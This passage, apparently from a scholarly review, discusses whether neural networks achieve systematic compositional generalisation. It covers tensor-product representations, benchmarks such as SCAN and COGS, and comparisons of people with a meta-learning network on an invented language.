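Some connectionists replied that systematicity was not real. *Connectionism and the language of thought* notes that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky instead accepted the challenge and tried to meet it with models that were not classical symbol systems. He represented each word by a list of numbers, called its filler vector, and each position in the sentence by another, called its role vector. Multiplying a filler vector by a role vector binds the word to its position, and adding up the results gives the representation of the whole sentence.

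Two-dimensional vectors are enough to show how this works. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary be (3, 1). Let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved one be (1, −1). To bind John to the role of lover, multiply each of John's numbers by each of the role's numbers. John's 1 gives the row 1, 1, and his 2 gives the row 2, 2. The result is a grid of four numbers, called a tensor product and written John ⊗ lover. The other bindings work in the same way:

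| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John ⊗ lover | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Mary ⊗ loved | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| Sum: "John loves Mary" | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |
| Mary ⊗ lover | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| John ⊗ loved | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| Sum: "Mary loves John" | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

Adding the vectors for John and Mary without their roles gives (4, 3) for both sentences, so the result doesn't show who loves whom. Including the roles gives the two sentences different grids.

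We can find the lover in "John loves Mary" by multiplying each row of its grid by the lover vector (1, 1), number by number, and adding the products. The top row gives 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2, and the bottom row gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. Multiplying the lover vector by itself in the same way gives 2, so we divide both results by 2 to get (1, 2), which is John. To find the loved one, we use the loved-one vector (1, −1) instead. The rows give 6 and 2, and halving them gives (3, 1), which is Mary. The same steps applied to the grid for "Mary loves John" give Mary as the lover and John as the loved one.

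The method works because the two role vectors are at right angles, so their dot product is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. When we ask for the lover, the loved one therefore contributes nothing to the answer. The example treats "loves" as fixed. Giving the verb its own role would require vectors with at least three numbers, because only two roles can be kept separate in two dimensions.

A tensor product could be an alternative to a language of thought or an implementation of one. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued in 1990 that it does not do what symbols do. The word "John" appears in the written sentence "John loves Mary", but John's vector (1, 2) is neither a row nor a column of the grid for that sentence. Fodor and McLaughlin inferred that the parts of a tensor product could not cause anything, since they are not present. But the multiplication that recovers John is the same operation a layer of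 network units performs on its inputs. If the next layer's weights match the lover role, its activity will depend on who the lover is. That seems to be as much causal influence as the argument needs, though it leaves open whether to call the recovered vector a part.

There is some evidence that the scheme affects behaviour. *Systematicity* compares people with simulated networks and reports that two widely used kinds generalised less than people did, while tensor networks overcame this limitation. The result shows that the structure helps when a designer supplies it, but it doesn't show that people use tensor products. It was also unclear to philosophers whether such models answered Fodor and Pylyshyn, and *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's among several unresolved cases. One reason for doubt is that a designer could wire a network to bind John to the role of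 lover but never to the role of loved one.

### Structured representations can be unsystematic too

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that symbol systems face the same difficulty. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) describes his example of a computer whose symbols include "John", "Mary", "Jane" and "loves". Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of the reversals. The machine builds every sentence from reusable parts, and the meaning of each sentence depends only on those parts and their arrangement, so its representations are compositional, but they are not systematic.

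Aizawa compared connectionists to the astronomer Ptolemy. Mercury and Venus never appear far from the Sun in the sky. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could get this result only by stipulating that parts of the planets' motions stayed lined up with the Sun, which nothing else in his system required. For Copernicus, it followed from the fact that both planets orbit the Sun more closely than the Earth does. A connectionist who adds a special condition to make networks systematic is like Ptolemy. But if a language of thought can have gaps, its defenders also need a special condition to rule them out.

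They might reply that a richer language of thought would have no gaps, in particular one with rules that apply to their own results. Such rules do guarantee some connections. If a system can represent a sentence and can put "not" in front of any sentence, it can also represent the negation, the negation of the negation, and so on. Aizawa answered that this doesn't guarantee that a system able to represent John's loving Mary can also represent Mary's loving John. He argued that for any finite set of sentences, one can write a grammar with such rules that produces some of them and leaves out others.

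Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that symbol systems can have gaps, but reply that such systems are systematic by default. To restrict a to the first position in a formula, a designer has to divide the symbols into classes and write a more complicated rule. A comparison with a list supports their reply. Removing bRa from a list of four sentences shortens the list, but excluding it from a grammar that combines a, b and R freely lengthens the grammar. So a preference for simple theories favours a system without gaps if minds use a grammar, but not if they use a list.

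This reply is reasonable, but it falls short of the guarantee that Fodor and Pylyshyn seemed to promise. The extra rule need not be very complicated. For example, Aizawa's machine could require the lover's name to come before the loved one's in the order John, Mary, Jane. And a preference for simple theories is not a fact about brains. Evolution or learning could have given minds extra rules, so we would still need to know why they did not. Steven Phillips and William Wilson, who share this dissatisfaction, have used category theory, a branch of mathematics, to try to pick out exactly the symbolic theories that have to be systematic.

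Eponon and colleagues apply Aizawa's comparison to current AI. They regard techniques such as prompting a language model to reason step by step as additions like Ptolemy's, because nothing in the design of the underlying network requires systematic behaviour. That may be true, but the design permits both systematic and unsystematic networks, so we can't infer from it whether a particular trained network is systematic.

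### A proof about when generalisation is guaranteed

Fodor, Pylyshyn and Aizawa were arguing about whole families of systems. Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, asks when a single network's correct answers in training guarantee correct answers on new combinations. Li's theorem gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified it. The condition starts from some correct way of solving the task in steps, such that every input to each step in the test has already occurred in training. The network must then meet three requirements:

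- Its own computation has the same layout of steps.
- In training, it never uses one internal state for two different intermediate results.
- In training, it never uses two internal states for the same intermediate result.

Li illustrates this with a task that has three inputs, each 0 or 1. The first step compares the first two inputs and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The second step compares that result with the third input in the same way. Training covers 000, 010, 001, 011, 101 and 111, which leaves 100 and 110 for the test. Training includes every step that these two new items require. For 100, the first step compares 1 with 0, as it did for 101. The second step compares the result, 1, with 0, as it did for 010.

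A network can fit the training examples without using these steps. For example, it could copy the second input whenever the first is 1, and otherwise compare the second with the third. That rule gets all six training examples right and both test items wrong. In Li's experiment, an ordinary network with no built-in steps had perfect training scores but got none of the test answers right in any of 25 runs. A network that met all three requirements got every test answer right.

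Removing any one of the requirements brought the test score back to zero. For one of these comparisons, Li dropped the examples 001 and 011. In the remaining four, the answer always equals the second input, so the network does not need the first input. It then uses the same internal state for 00 and 10, although the first step should give different results for them.

In another comparison, Li kept all six examples but left out the part of the training that compresses the internal states. A network trained this way can represent 01 and 10 differently, even though the first step should give 1 for both. Its second step must then learn how to handle each one separately. The training examples included 01 followed by 0 but never 10 followed by 0, so they don't determine the network's answer to the test item 100. Merging the two states lets the network apply what it learned from one combination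 to the other.

Li's proof assumes much of the conclusion that dependable compositional behaviour needs structured representations. To show that the condition is necessary, Li assumes that a network can guarantee generalisation only if every input to its components in the test has already occurred in training, "or an equivalent condition holds". Such a network gets every answer right using steps that occurred in training, so its own computation counts as a correct solution, and the network trivially has the same layout as that solution. The assumption is also hard to apply to some simple cases. For example, a network that doubles numbers by a single multiplication will also double numbers that were not in its training data, and it is unclear whether this satisfies an "equivalent condition".

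The theorem also doesn't explain where the layout comes from. Li built it into the example, and describes knowing the right structure as the main obstacle to using the result on realistic tasks. The theorem doesn't imply that a network without the three properties will fail, either. As Li notes, a network's random starting weights could happen to give the right answer to everything. Since a network can get a perfect test score without the three properties, the theorem doesn't allow anyone to infer structure from the score alone.

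Even when a network has structure, its score may not show which structure it has. A network for Li's task could compare the second and third inputs before bringing in the first. The six training examples cover every input that these steps need for the test items 100 and 110, so this network could also meet Li's condition and get both items right. It would agree on all eight combinations with a network that compares the first two inputs first, but it would never compute whether those two match.

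## Testing neural networks on new combinations

To find out whether a network can combine parts, researchers usually train it on some combinations and test it on new ones whose parts all occurred in training. Training might include "walk", "walk twice" and "jump", but no command that joins "jump" to another word. The test would then include "jump twice". A network that had only stored each training command with its answer would fail, as Evans's list speaker does with a new name.

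A random split is much easier. If a language has thousands of commands and the network trains on 80% of them, most of the rest differ only slightly from a command in the training set.

### Hadley's three levels

New combinations can be more or less remote from training. In 1994 the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley distinguished three levels of systematicity, which Vegner and colleagues use to classify modern tests:

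- Weak systematicity is the ability to handle new combinations of words that have all occurred in the same grammatical positions before. After training on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", a weakly systematic network can handle "Mary loves John", since Mary has already been a subject and John an object.
- Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences inside sentences. If training also includes "Jim knows that John loves Mary", the network can handle "Jim knows that Mary loves John".
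- Strong systematicity covers words in positions that they never occupied in training. A network that has met "hedgehog" only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", can handle "A girl said that Emma called the hedgehog".

Hadley thought that the strong level came closest to what people do, and he argued that none of the networks he examined matched people.

### SCAN

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested more modern networks with SCAN, a small artificial language. Its 13 words form 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. "Jump left" means turning left and then jumping, "jump around left" means doing that four times, and "walk after run" means running and then walking. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and then produce the actions one at a time. They tried 180 designs, generally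 with five training runs each. They split the commands into training and test sets in three ways, and did the third split twice, withholding different commands each time.

| Split | Training set | Test set | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | Commands needing up to 22 actions | Commands needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| New command, "turn left" | "Turn left" on its own, plus commands without it | Longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
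| New command, "jump" | "Jump" on its own, plus commands without it | Longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% |

The random split was so easy that one network got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands. Even a training set half that size contained every test phrase without "and" or "after", eight times on average. The test commands were new mostly in how they paired familiar phrases.

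The network did better with "turn left" than with "jump" because it had often produced a left turn in the middle of a sequence, since turning left is part of other commands such as "walk left". It had produced a jump only in response to "jump" alone. Even with "turn left", one network carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left", a mistake that is hard to imagine in a person who understood the words.

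One objection to the "jump" test is that nothing in the training set shows that "jump" belongs with "walk" and "run", which can take "left", rather than with "turn left", which can't. But "twice" applies to both groups, so a learner who was unsure about "jump left" should still have managed "jump twice". Lake and Baroni also tried adding longer "jump" commands to the training set. With eight of them, the network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The network could generalise, but it needed many more examples than someone who had grasped a rule would.

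### Simple ways to solve SCAN

High scores on SCAN can mislead too. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) suspected that a network could score well by translating the command piece by piece, in order, so they removed the connection that feeds each output action back into the network. Two kinds of networks without this connection still scored 100% on the random split. On "turn left" they averaged 92.0% and 90.8%, while the intact versions averaged 81.1% and 59.1%.

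Bastings and colleagues then reversed the task, so that the networks had to turn actions back into commands. This requires some memory of the output, because walking and then running could be "walk and run" or "run after walk", and the right joining word depends on which phrase the network wrote first. On the reversed random split, the intact networks scored 99.8%, while the cut-down ones scored 61.1% and 51.2%.

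Bastings and colleagues concluded that networks can succeed on SCAN without using composition in any interesting way. That seems right about the richer kinds of composition, but a network that translates piece by piece does reuse parts, unlike a lookup table. The random split can't distinguish such a network from one with a fuller grammar.

### Five tests instead of one

Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, thought that researchers disagreed about networks partly because they meant different things by "compositional". They separated five abilities and tested for each one in an artificial language whose commands edit lists of symbols. For example, "swap_first_last copy remove_second A B C , D E" means: remove the second list, copy what is left, and swap its first and last symbols. The answer is C B A. The five tests are:

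1. Systematicity: can the network apply two familiar operations in a sequence that never occurred in training?
2. Productivity: after training on commands with up to eight operations, can it handle nine or more?
3. Localism: does it work out each part separately before using the result? If so, replacing "remove_second A B C , D E" with "A B C" should leave the final answer unchanged.
4. Substitutivity: does the answer stay the same when a synonym replaces one of the words?
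5. Overgeneralisation: when the training set contains exceptions to a rule, does the network apply the rule to them anyway at some stage of training?

In the last test, a wrong answer can be evidence of a rule. A child who says "goed" has probably not heard it from an adult, so the mistake suggests that the child is adding "-ed" to a stem. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would not record this evidence.

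### COGS and its notation

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) moved closer to ordinary language with a test in which a network reads an English sentence and writes its meaning in a logical notation. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1), which means that there is a cat and that it does the smiling. The numbers are the words' positions in the sentence, counting from zero.

The training set has 24,155 examples, and the test covers 21 kinds of new combination with 1,000 sentences each. Eighteen are lexical, meaning that a familiar word appears in a familiar structure where it has not occurred before, as with the hedgehog. The other three are structural. Two involve deeper nesting, with at most two levels in training and three to twelve in the test. In the third, phrases such as "on the plate" modify only objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but modify subjects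 in the test ("The cake on the table burned").

The networks scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences and 16–35% on the new combinations. Scores on the new combinations varied considerably between runs that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

Part of this failure came from the notation. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) noticed in *ReCOGS* that the "x" and the underscore in "x_1" are redundant, because the number alone identifies the thing. Removing them changes no meanings, but it raised one network's accuracy from 62% to 81% on sentences like "James rolled Paula", where "Paula" had occurred in training only as a single word. In the original notation, a comma came before "x" 44,846 times in training and before "Emma", the most common name, only 4,279 times. The network had therefore learned to predict "x" after a comma, even where a name was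 correct.

Tests on nested clauses had a different problem, because deeper nesting also makes sentences longer, and longer sentences need position numbers that were absent from training. When Wu and colleagues joined existing training sentences together, which added length without adding depth, most of the failure disappeared.

Wu and colleagues also raised one network's score on modified subjects from 0% to 83% by adding phrases like "a leaf painting the spaceship" to the training set. This result is less clearly about notation, since some of the added examples show that subjects can take modifying phrases. The researchers accept that a learner who had met such phrases only on objects could reasonably conclude that only objects can take them.

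The revised benchmark, ReCOGS, is nevertheless harder than COGS overall. It replaces the position numbers with random ones, which lowers scores because the networks had relied on the numbers matching the word order. The original notation therefore understated the networks' abilities in some respects and overstated them in others.

### What later models achieved

Later work has improved on these early scores. In *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks*, Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2021) tested Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. By changing design details and the form of the output, they raised the best COGS score for small networks without pretraining from 35% to 78%. Their scores on SCAN's "jump" split stayed near zero as they varied the networks' size and other features, but they mention another team's specialised design that solved SCAN perfectly.

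Pretraining, or training first on a large body of general text, made a bigger difference on "jump". T5, a pretrained model from Google, reached 95% on that split and 83% on COGS. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that pretraining on non-English text or computer code also improved scores on both tests. Both tests use English, so the benefit can't come only from having read similar English sentences. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly lowered scores.

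Progress on one benchmark often failed to carry over to another. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, compared six kinds of model on 18 splits of four datasets. BART, another pretrained model, came close to T5 on COGS, with 79%, but scored 0.4% on the "jump" split. The average correlation between model rankings on different splits was only 0.22, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Six models are few for such a comparison, but chance explains only part of the disagreement, since rankings from repeated runs on the same split had a correlation of 0.76.

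Some of the disagreement may arise because the benchmarks test different levels of systematicity. According to Vegner and colleagues, SCAN's random split and the systematicity test of Hupkes and colleagues probably test only the weak level. Tests with longer sequences require at least quasi-systematicity. SCAN's "jump" split is meant to test strong systematicity, though without nested clauses, and all the COGS cases require strong systematicity. Vegner and colleagues recommend SLOG, a successor to COGS that adds 17 new kinds of case.

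Their verdict on COGS needs qualifying, because Hadley's strong level evidently includes tasks of very different difficulty. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) argues that the lexical cases amount to filling in fixed templates. The word "hedgehog" is in a new position, but the network was trained on many examples of the sentence pattern with other nouns. T5's scores support this argument. It gets 97% of the lexical cases right, but 0% of both the modified subjects and the deeper nested clauses.

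### When nobody knows what a model has seen

All these tests depend on knowing what the network was trained on. For a large language model, outsiders usually don't know. The training text may include the test itself, since SCAN and COGS have been public for years. Writing a new test doesn't remove the problem of earlier exposure. If an experimenter leaves "hedgehog" out of object position in a small training set, a language model's earlier training text will still contain many sentences in which someone sees or feeds a hedgehog, so a test designed for strong systematicity tests only the weak kind.

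There are several remedies, none of them complete:

- Experimenters can use invented words, so that no memory of those words can help. Sun and colleagues found that unfamiliar words lowered the scores of pretrained models. That suggests earlier scores owed something to exposure, although odd strings of letters may also be harder for a model to process.
- They can keep a test private. This stops the test items from leaking into the training text, but it doesn't make the words or sentence patterns any less familiar.
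- They can train a network from scratch, as Lake and Baroni did. This gives full control, but the result is about that network and not about a commercial language model. Vegner and colleagues think that claims of strong systematicity may have to stay within this limit.

In *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024), pretrained models scored much higher on a random split than on withheld combinations. This is indirect evidence that pretraining had not already made those combinations familiar, since we would expect a smaller gap if it had.

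*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models treat made-up words as English speakers do. The models could make sense of unusual new combinations, but they didn't learn to avoid the ones that speakers avoid, such as "the asleep child". Unlike models that fail on new combinations, these models combine words too freely.

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages to five models or model settings, gave no example outputs, and asked for text that followed the rules. They chose rules that conflict with common patterns in ordinary text, so a model that just continued with likely words would tend to break them. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly, though performance varied a lot. The models included GPT-4o and Llama, which are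 well behind the current frontier. The result is still good evidence against the idea that such models only repeat words that tend to occur together. However, the rules were given in ordinary English, so the study doesn't show how the models combined them.

### Tests from 2026

Other recent experiments test longer or more crowded tasks. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) gives models web pages built from familiar components, such as forms and menus. As the number of components rose from three to eight, success fell from 85% to 19% for Qwen3-8B and from 97% to 46% for GPT-4o-mini. Some decline was inevitable because each component is another chance to fail, but independent failures would have lowered the rates only to about 65% and 92%, so having the components together caused extra trouble. The researchers' method raised the rates at eight components to 61%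 and 88%, so the models could evidently handle many of these combinations with the right help.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, say that language models remain unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones, even though they now outperform humans on some tasks. They propose using a harness, a program that controls what a model reads at each step. The most successful harness keeps a long document outside the model. The model writes code that divides the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model, and combines the answers. After training on short tasks, this system handled tasks 2 to 64 times longer, while the model alone improved less. The system as a whole is productive to that extent, but ordinary code does much of the combining, so the result is weaker evidence about what happens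 inside the network.

The training set's contents also matter for larger models. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) examines which training combinations help a network handle new ones. One factor is whether each component has occurred in each position, which closely resembles Hadley's condition for weak systematicity. Another is whether training includes different combinations that are equivalent to each other. Adding such combinations made two pretrained models, with one billion and eight billion weights, better at predicting the output of computer code.

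These experiments provide little evidence about the best models of late 2026. Zhang and colleagues do include one, GPT-6 Astra, but only inside the harness and as a reference for the smaller model they trained. The low scores above therefore don't establish limits on current systems.

### What a pass and a failure establish

Researchers also differ about what they are testing for. In *Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models* (2024), McCurdy and colleagues asked people who work on language and AI how far they agreed with a definition of compositional behaviour and with several statements about how to study it. Under this definition, a model behaves compositionally if it tends to get a whole input right when it gets the parts right. People decide what counts as a part.

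The definition doesn't mention training, so it is convenient for language models whose training data is unknown. Vegner and colleagues object that, for the same reason, it can't settle whether a model is systematic. For example, Evans's list speaker would satisfy it after memorising all hundred sentences. The definition describes a useful kind of reliability, but a model could be reliable in this way without generalising at all.

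If the experimenters controlled the training, a high score on thousands of withheld combinations shows that the network isn't just recalling whole inputs and must be using something it learned from other combinations. The score doesn't identify the parts or the rule the network uses, and it supports only the level of systematicity that the test required. Success may not extend even to similar rules, as Goodale and Mascarenhas found when they made small changes to the languages given to a network trained by meta-learning (practising on many small languages). Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, think that thorough testing outside the range of training can show whether a network's operations respect structure, but that checking its representations requires a model that researchers can inspect.

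A failure shows that a particular network, given its training, did not generalise in the format of the test. The reason may be the notation, the length of the items, or a training set that allows more than one sensible conclusion. The network may also have structured representations that a later stage of processing fails to use. Since compositional representations can be unsystematic, as in Aizawa's example, even a real lack of systematicity would not prove that a network's representations have no parts.

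Chance also affects whether a network generalizes. In *Memorize or generalize?*, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) trained 50,000 networks of identical design to apply small tables of substitutions in sequence. Most learned every combination they practised but did poorly on withheld inputs. About 2% got more than 80% of the withheld items right, and the order of the training examples seemed to matter more than the starting weights. An experimenter who had trained only ten of these networks would probably have seen no successes and might have wrongly concluded that the design could not do the task. It could, but ordinary training rarely produced a network that did. This matters because Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why systematic minds are the norm, not just of how they are possible.

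## Giving people and a network the same test

Benchmarks such as SCAN compare networks with a perfect rule-follower, a standard that people may not meet either. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) therefore gave people and a network the same problems in a small invented language. The network did slightly better than the people, and Lake and Baroni concluded that they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Later tests of their networks make that conclusion doubtful, but did not include people.

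### The invented language

The language has seven words. Four of them each stand for a coloured disc. Let "dax" be red, "wif" green, "lug" blue and "zup" yellow. The other three are operations:

- "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" means red, red, red.
- "Blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green.
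- "Kiki" swaps whatever comes before it with whatever comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, red.

Participants had to work this out from 14 examples, each pairing an instruction with its discs. They then had to produce the discs for ten new instructions.

In the instruction "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep", "kiki" applies last, so it divides the instruction into two parts. The first part, "zup blicket wif", gives yellow, green, yellow, and the second, "dax fep", gives red, red, red. "Kiki" puts the second part first, so the answer is red, red, red, yellow, green, yellow. The examples showed "zup" only on its own, much as SCAN's training set showed "jump" only on its own. They also had at most five words and four discs, so this instruction is longer than any the participants had studied.

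### How people did

Lake and Baroni recruited 30 people online and excluded five who failed attention checks. Each person had a different random assignment of words to colours and operations. They learned each operation from two examples before seeing any instructions that combined operations. The examples stayed on the screen throughout the test, so nobody had to remember them.

The remaining 25 people got 80.7% of the answers exactly right, and 72.5% when the answer was longer than any they had studied. Guessing at random among the six colours would get even a two-disc answer right only 2.8% of the time. All ten test instructions were new, so they can't have been recalling whole instructions.

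Excluding participants raised the reported accuracy somewhat. *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (Lake, Linzen and Baroni, 2019), which first reported the same data, put accuracy at 72.0% with nobody excluded. People who passed the study phase scored between 83% and 88% on the individual operations and 76.0% on combinations of them. Recurrent networks trained on only the 14 examples never got more than 2.5% of the new instructions right.

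People's mistakes followed patterns. In 24.4% of them, the person gave one disc for each word, as if "fep" were the name of another colour. In 23.3% of the mistakes on "kiki" instructions, the person joined the two parts without swapping them.

To test whether people start with such assumptions, Lake and Baroni asked 29 other people to guess the meanings of seven instructions without any examples. Eighteen gave one disc per word, 23 kept the discs in the order of the words, and 27 gave every instruction a different meaning. The last preference is useful for learning a language because it rules out the hypothesis that all the words mean the same thing. The first two are reasonable guesses, but they are wrong for this language.

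### Meta-learning for compositionality

The network prepared for the test by practising on many other languages. Lake and Baroni call this method meta-learning for compositionality, and it works as follows:

1. A program invents a language with four colour words and three randomly generated operations.
2. It writes study examples and test instructions in that language.
3. It joins the study examples and one test instruction into a single string, which becomes the input to a small Transformer with about 1.4 million weights.
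4. The Transformer produces a sequence of colours, and backpropagation adjusts its weights to make the target sequence more likely.
5. The program moves on to another language, in which "dax" may be a different colour or the name of an operation.

The network went through 100,000 training languages 50 times. Because the meanings kept changing, remembering what "dax" had meant before didn't help, and the network could do well only by using the study examples in its current input. Lake and Baroni then froze the weights and gave the network the language that people had learned. They had kept that language out of the training set, along with every version of it that only renamed the words or colours.

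Goodale and Mascarenhas think "pretraining" would be a better name for the method. Some other kinds of meta-learning let a network adjust its weights for a new task, but this network keeps the weights it already has. It also can't process a word or colour outside its fixed vocabulary.

The main version of the network also learned to make mistakes. In training, the target was the correct answer for 80% of the test instructions and an imitation of a human error for the other 20%. Lake and Baroni chose 20% to match people's error rate. Half of the imitations gave one disc per word, and the rest applied the rules but randomly reversed the roles of the words on either side of an operation.

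| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors with one disc per word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors on "kiki" instructions that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The network's figures come from sampling its answers according to the probabilities it gave them. The close match in overall accuracy is unsurprising, because the training aimed for about 80%. More impressively, the best of ten training runs got every instruction right when the network gave only its most probable answer. An identical Transformer trained without the practice languages got none right.

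Lake and Baroni also compared several models by how probable each one made the answers that people actually gave. The scores are log probabilities, so closer to zero is better. The network scored −358.1, and a symbolic model that applied the correct rules but sometimes made the same two kinds of error scored −357.2. A model with explicit rules and a network without them therefore fit the human answers about equally well, so these scores don't show which is more like a person.

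When there were no examples, the network predicted people's guesses much better than a symbolic model did (−693.1 against −1,008.5). However, the network had trained on other participants' guesses, while the symbolic model had only the three preferences its designers built in. Griffiths and colleagues cite this study to support the claim that meta-trained networks capture the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models. The claim holds on the guessing task, but on the main task it holds only against symbolic models that don't include the human errors. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) combines the two approaches and tunes the combined model on new answers from 166 people.

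### Testing the network again

Ten instructions are a small sample of what the language can express. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a version of the network trained only on correct answers, because it generalised best. They kept the original study examples and used Lake and Baroni's own code to generate 100 instructions in the same language. They tried each instruction under every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 of them correctly under every assignment, 24 under some, and 25 under none.

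They looked closely at one instruction, which in the words used above is "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". The correct answer is yellow, yellow, yellow, red, yellow, red. The original test had included the same instruction with "zup" in place of "dax", and the network had got it right. But the answer to that version is six yellow discs whether "kiki" or "blicket" applies last, so a mistake about how to group the words would not show.

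With "dax" first, the network gave the correct answer under only 46% of the 4,320 assignments. Another 24% of its answers fit the reading on which "blicket" applies last. This reading is possible, although the study examples had only single colours on either side of "blicket". The remaining 30% fit no reading.

The network's accuracy also depended on which colour appeared only on its own in the study examples. It was 62% when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. A system that had learned the rules would be equally accurate in both cases, because the rules are the same for every colour.

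Lake suggested that Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffle the study examples, in case the network had trouble with one particular order. Shuffling raised the overall accuracy to 64%, so the order explained part of the failure. But accuracy still differed by colour, at 76% for red and 41% for yellow. Goodale and Mascarenhas add that the order should not have mattered.

They also changed what "fep" meant. In training, every operation had produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn to repeat a colour any number of times within this range, though less reliably for the higher numbers. It could not learn to repeat it once or nine times. The failure at nine might be due to a limit on the length of its answers, since it had never had to produce more than eight discs, but that can't explain the failure at one.

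When the new meaning of "fep" was outside the range, the network failed even on instructions whose answers it could have copied from the study examples. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained a new network without any operations that produced four discs. It could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although its training had included shorter and longer repetitions.

Woydt and colleagues tested another of the released networks on the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside to monitor training. Of these, 179 used the same combination of operations as a language in the training set and differed only in their words and colours, so the network may have been recognising familiar combinations. This can't explain its success on the language that people learned, because the training set contained no version of that language with different words and colours.

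The network's accuracy was also uneven. On the worst of the 200 languages it got 41% of the answers right, partly because it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice". This was apparently the version trained to imitate human errors, so some mistakes were expected, but the errors it had practised did not include confusing those two words.

### How much the failures count against the network

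Goodale and Mascarenhas did not give their new instructions to people. They strongly suspect that people would do better, and for some of the tests this is hard to dispute. Someone who can learn to repeat a colour three or five times can surely learn to repeat it four times. For the other tests, we would need to try them on people. We can't tell from the original human data whether colour matters to people, because with 25 participants and six colours, only about four people would have had yellow as the colour shown on its own.

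The re-test also set a stricter standard than people had faced. An instruction counted among the 51 only if the network never got it wrong under any assignment. People got about one answer in five wrong, so a large enough group of them would probably get every instruction wrong at least once. Occasional slips would not explain the 25 instructions that the network always got wrong. A few of these may have another reasonable grouping, in which case the network could be consistent and still not match the answer key.

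Lake and Baroni had already acknowledged some of the limits. Their method reduced errors to 0.22% on SCAN's "jump" test and to 0.87% on the lexical cases in COGS, but it failed completely on SCAN's length test and on the three structural cases in COGS. They wrote that the method does not automatically handle kinds of generalisation the network has not practised. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, repeat the point and suggest a solution may require larger networks and more varied practice.

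So Lake and Baroni's own account of the method would lead us to expect the failures to repeat a colour once or nine times. These failures still count against calling the network's generalisation human-like without qualification. The acknowledged limits don't cover the network's failures within the original language or the effect of colour, since neither involved a new kind of rule.

### Are human errors different?

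It may seem unfair to demand perfection from a network when people make mistakes too. The traditional reply is that human errors are failures of performance and leave competence intact. Goodale and Mascarenhas give the example of someone who stumbles over a sentence about Bill because of a bad experience with a person of that name. We would not conclude that this person's grammar cannot handle the word "Bill".

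They argue that this defence does not apply to the network, because they tested the version that seemed intended as a model of competence and was trained without human errors. They add that if the aim is only to imitate human performance, the result does not bear on Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, which was to explain systematicity.

Their argument works best if people's errors in this task were slips, but many don't look like slips. Forgetting can't be the cause, because the examples were on the screen. The most common error patterns also match the guesses that other people made without seeing any examples. This suggests that some participants were following a simpler, wrong rule. They had failed to learn this language, but they may still have been combining parts in a regular way.

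Woydt and colleagues similarly distinguish consistent errors, which come from a wrong assumption, from erratic ones, which they consider much more damaging to a claim of systematicity. A network whose answer changes with the colour of a disc is making erratic errors in this sense.

A network's errors could in principle also be failures of performance. Griffiths and colleagues note that memory limits, which linguists use to explain people's trouble with some long sentences, may also explain some of networks' trouble with long inputs. The gain from shuffling the examples shows that something besides their content affects this network's answers. But anyone who attributes the effect of colour to performance has to say what is interfering and predict when the effect will go away. The instructions were equally long whichever colour was involved, so input length does not explain the effect.

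### How teaching affects what people generalise

Other experiments confirm that people can generalise from very little. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people met a new verb in active sentences and then had to use it in passive ones. They almost always did so, even with no explicit evidence of what the verb meant. They may have treated the task as a puzzle rather than as ordinary language, but they still had to know how active and passive sentences correspond.

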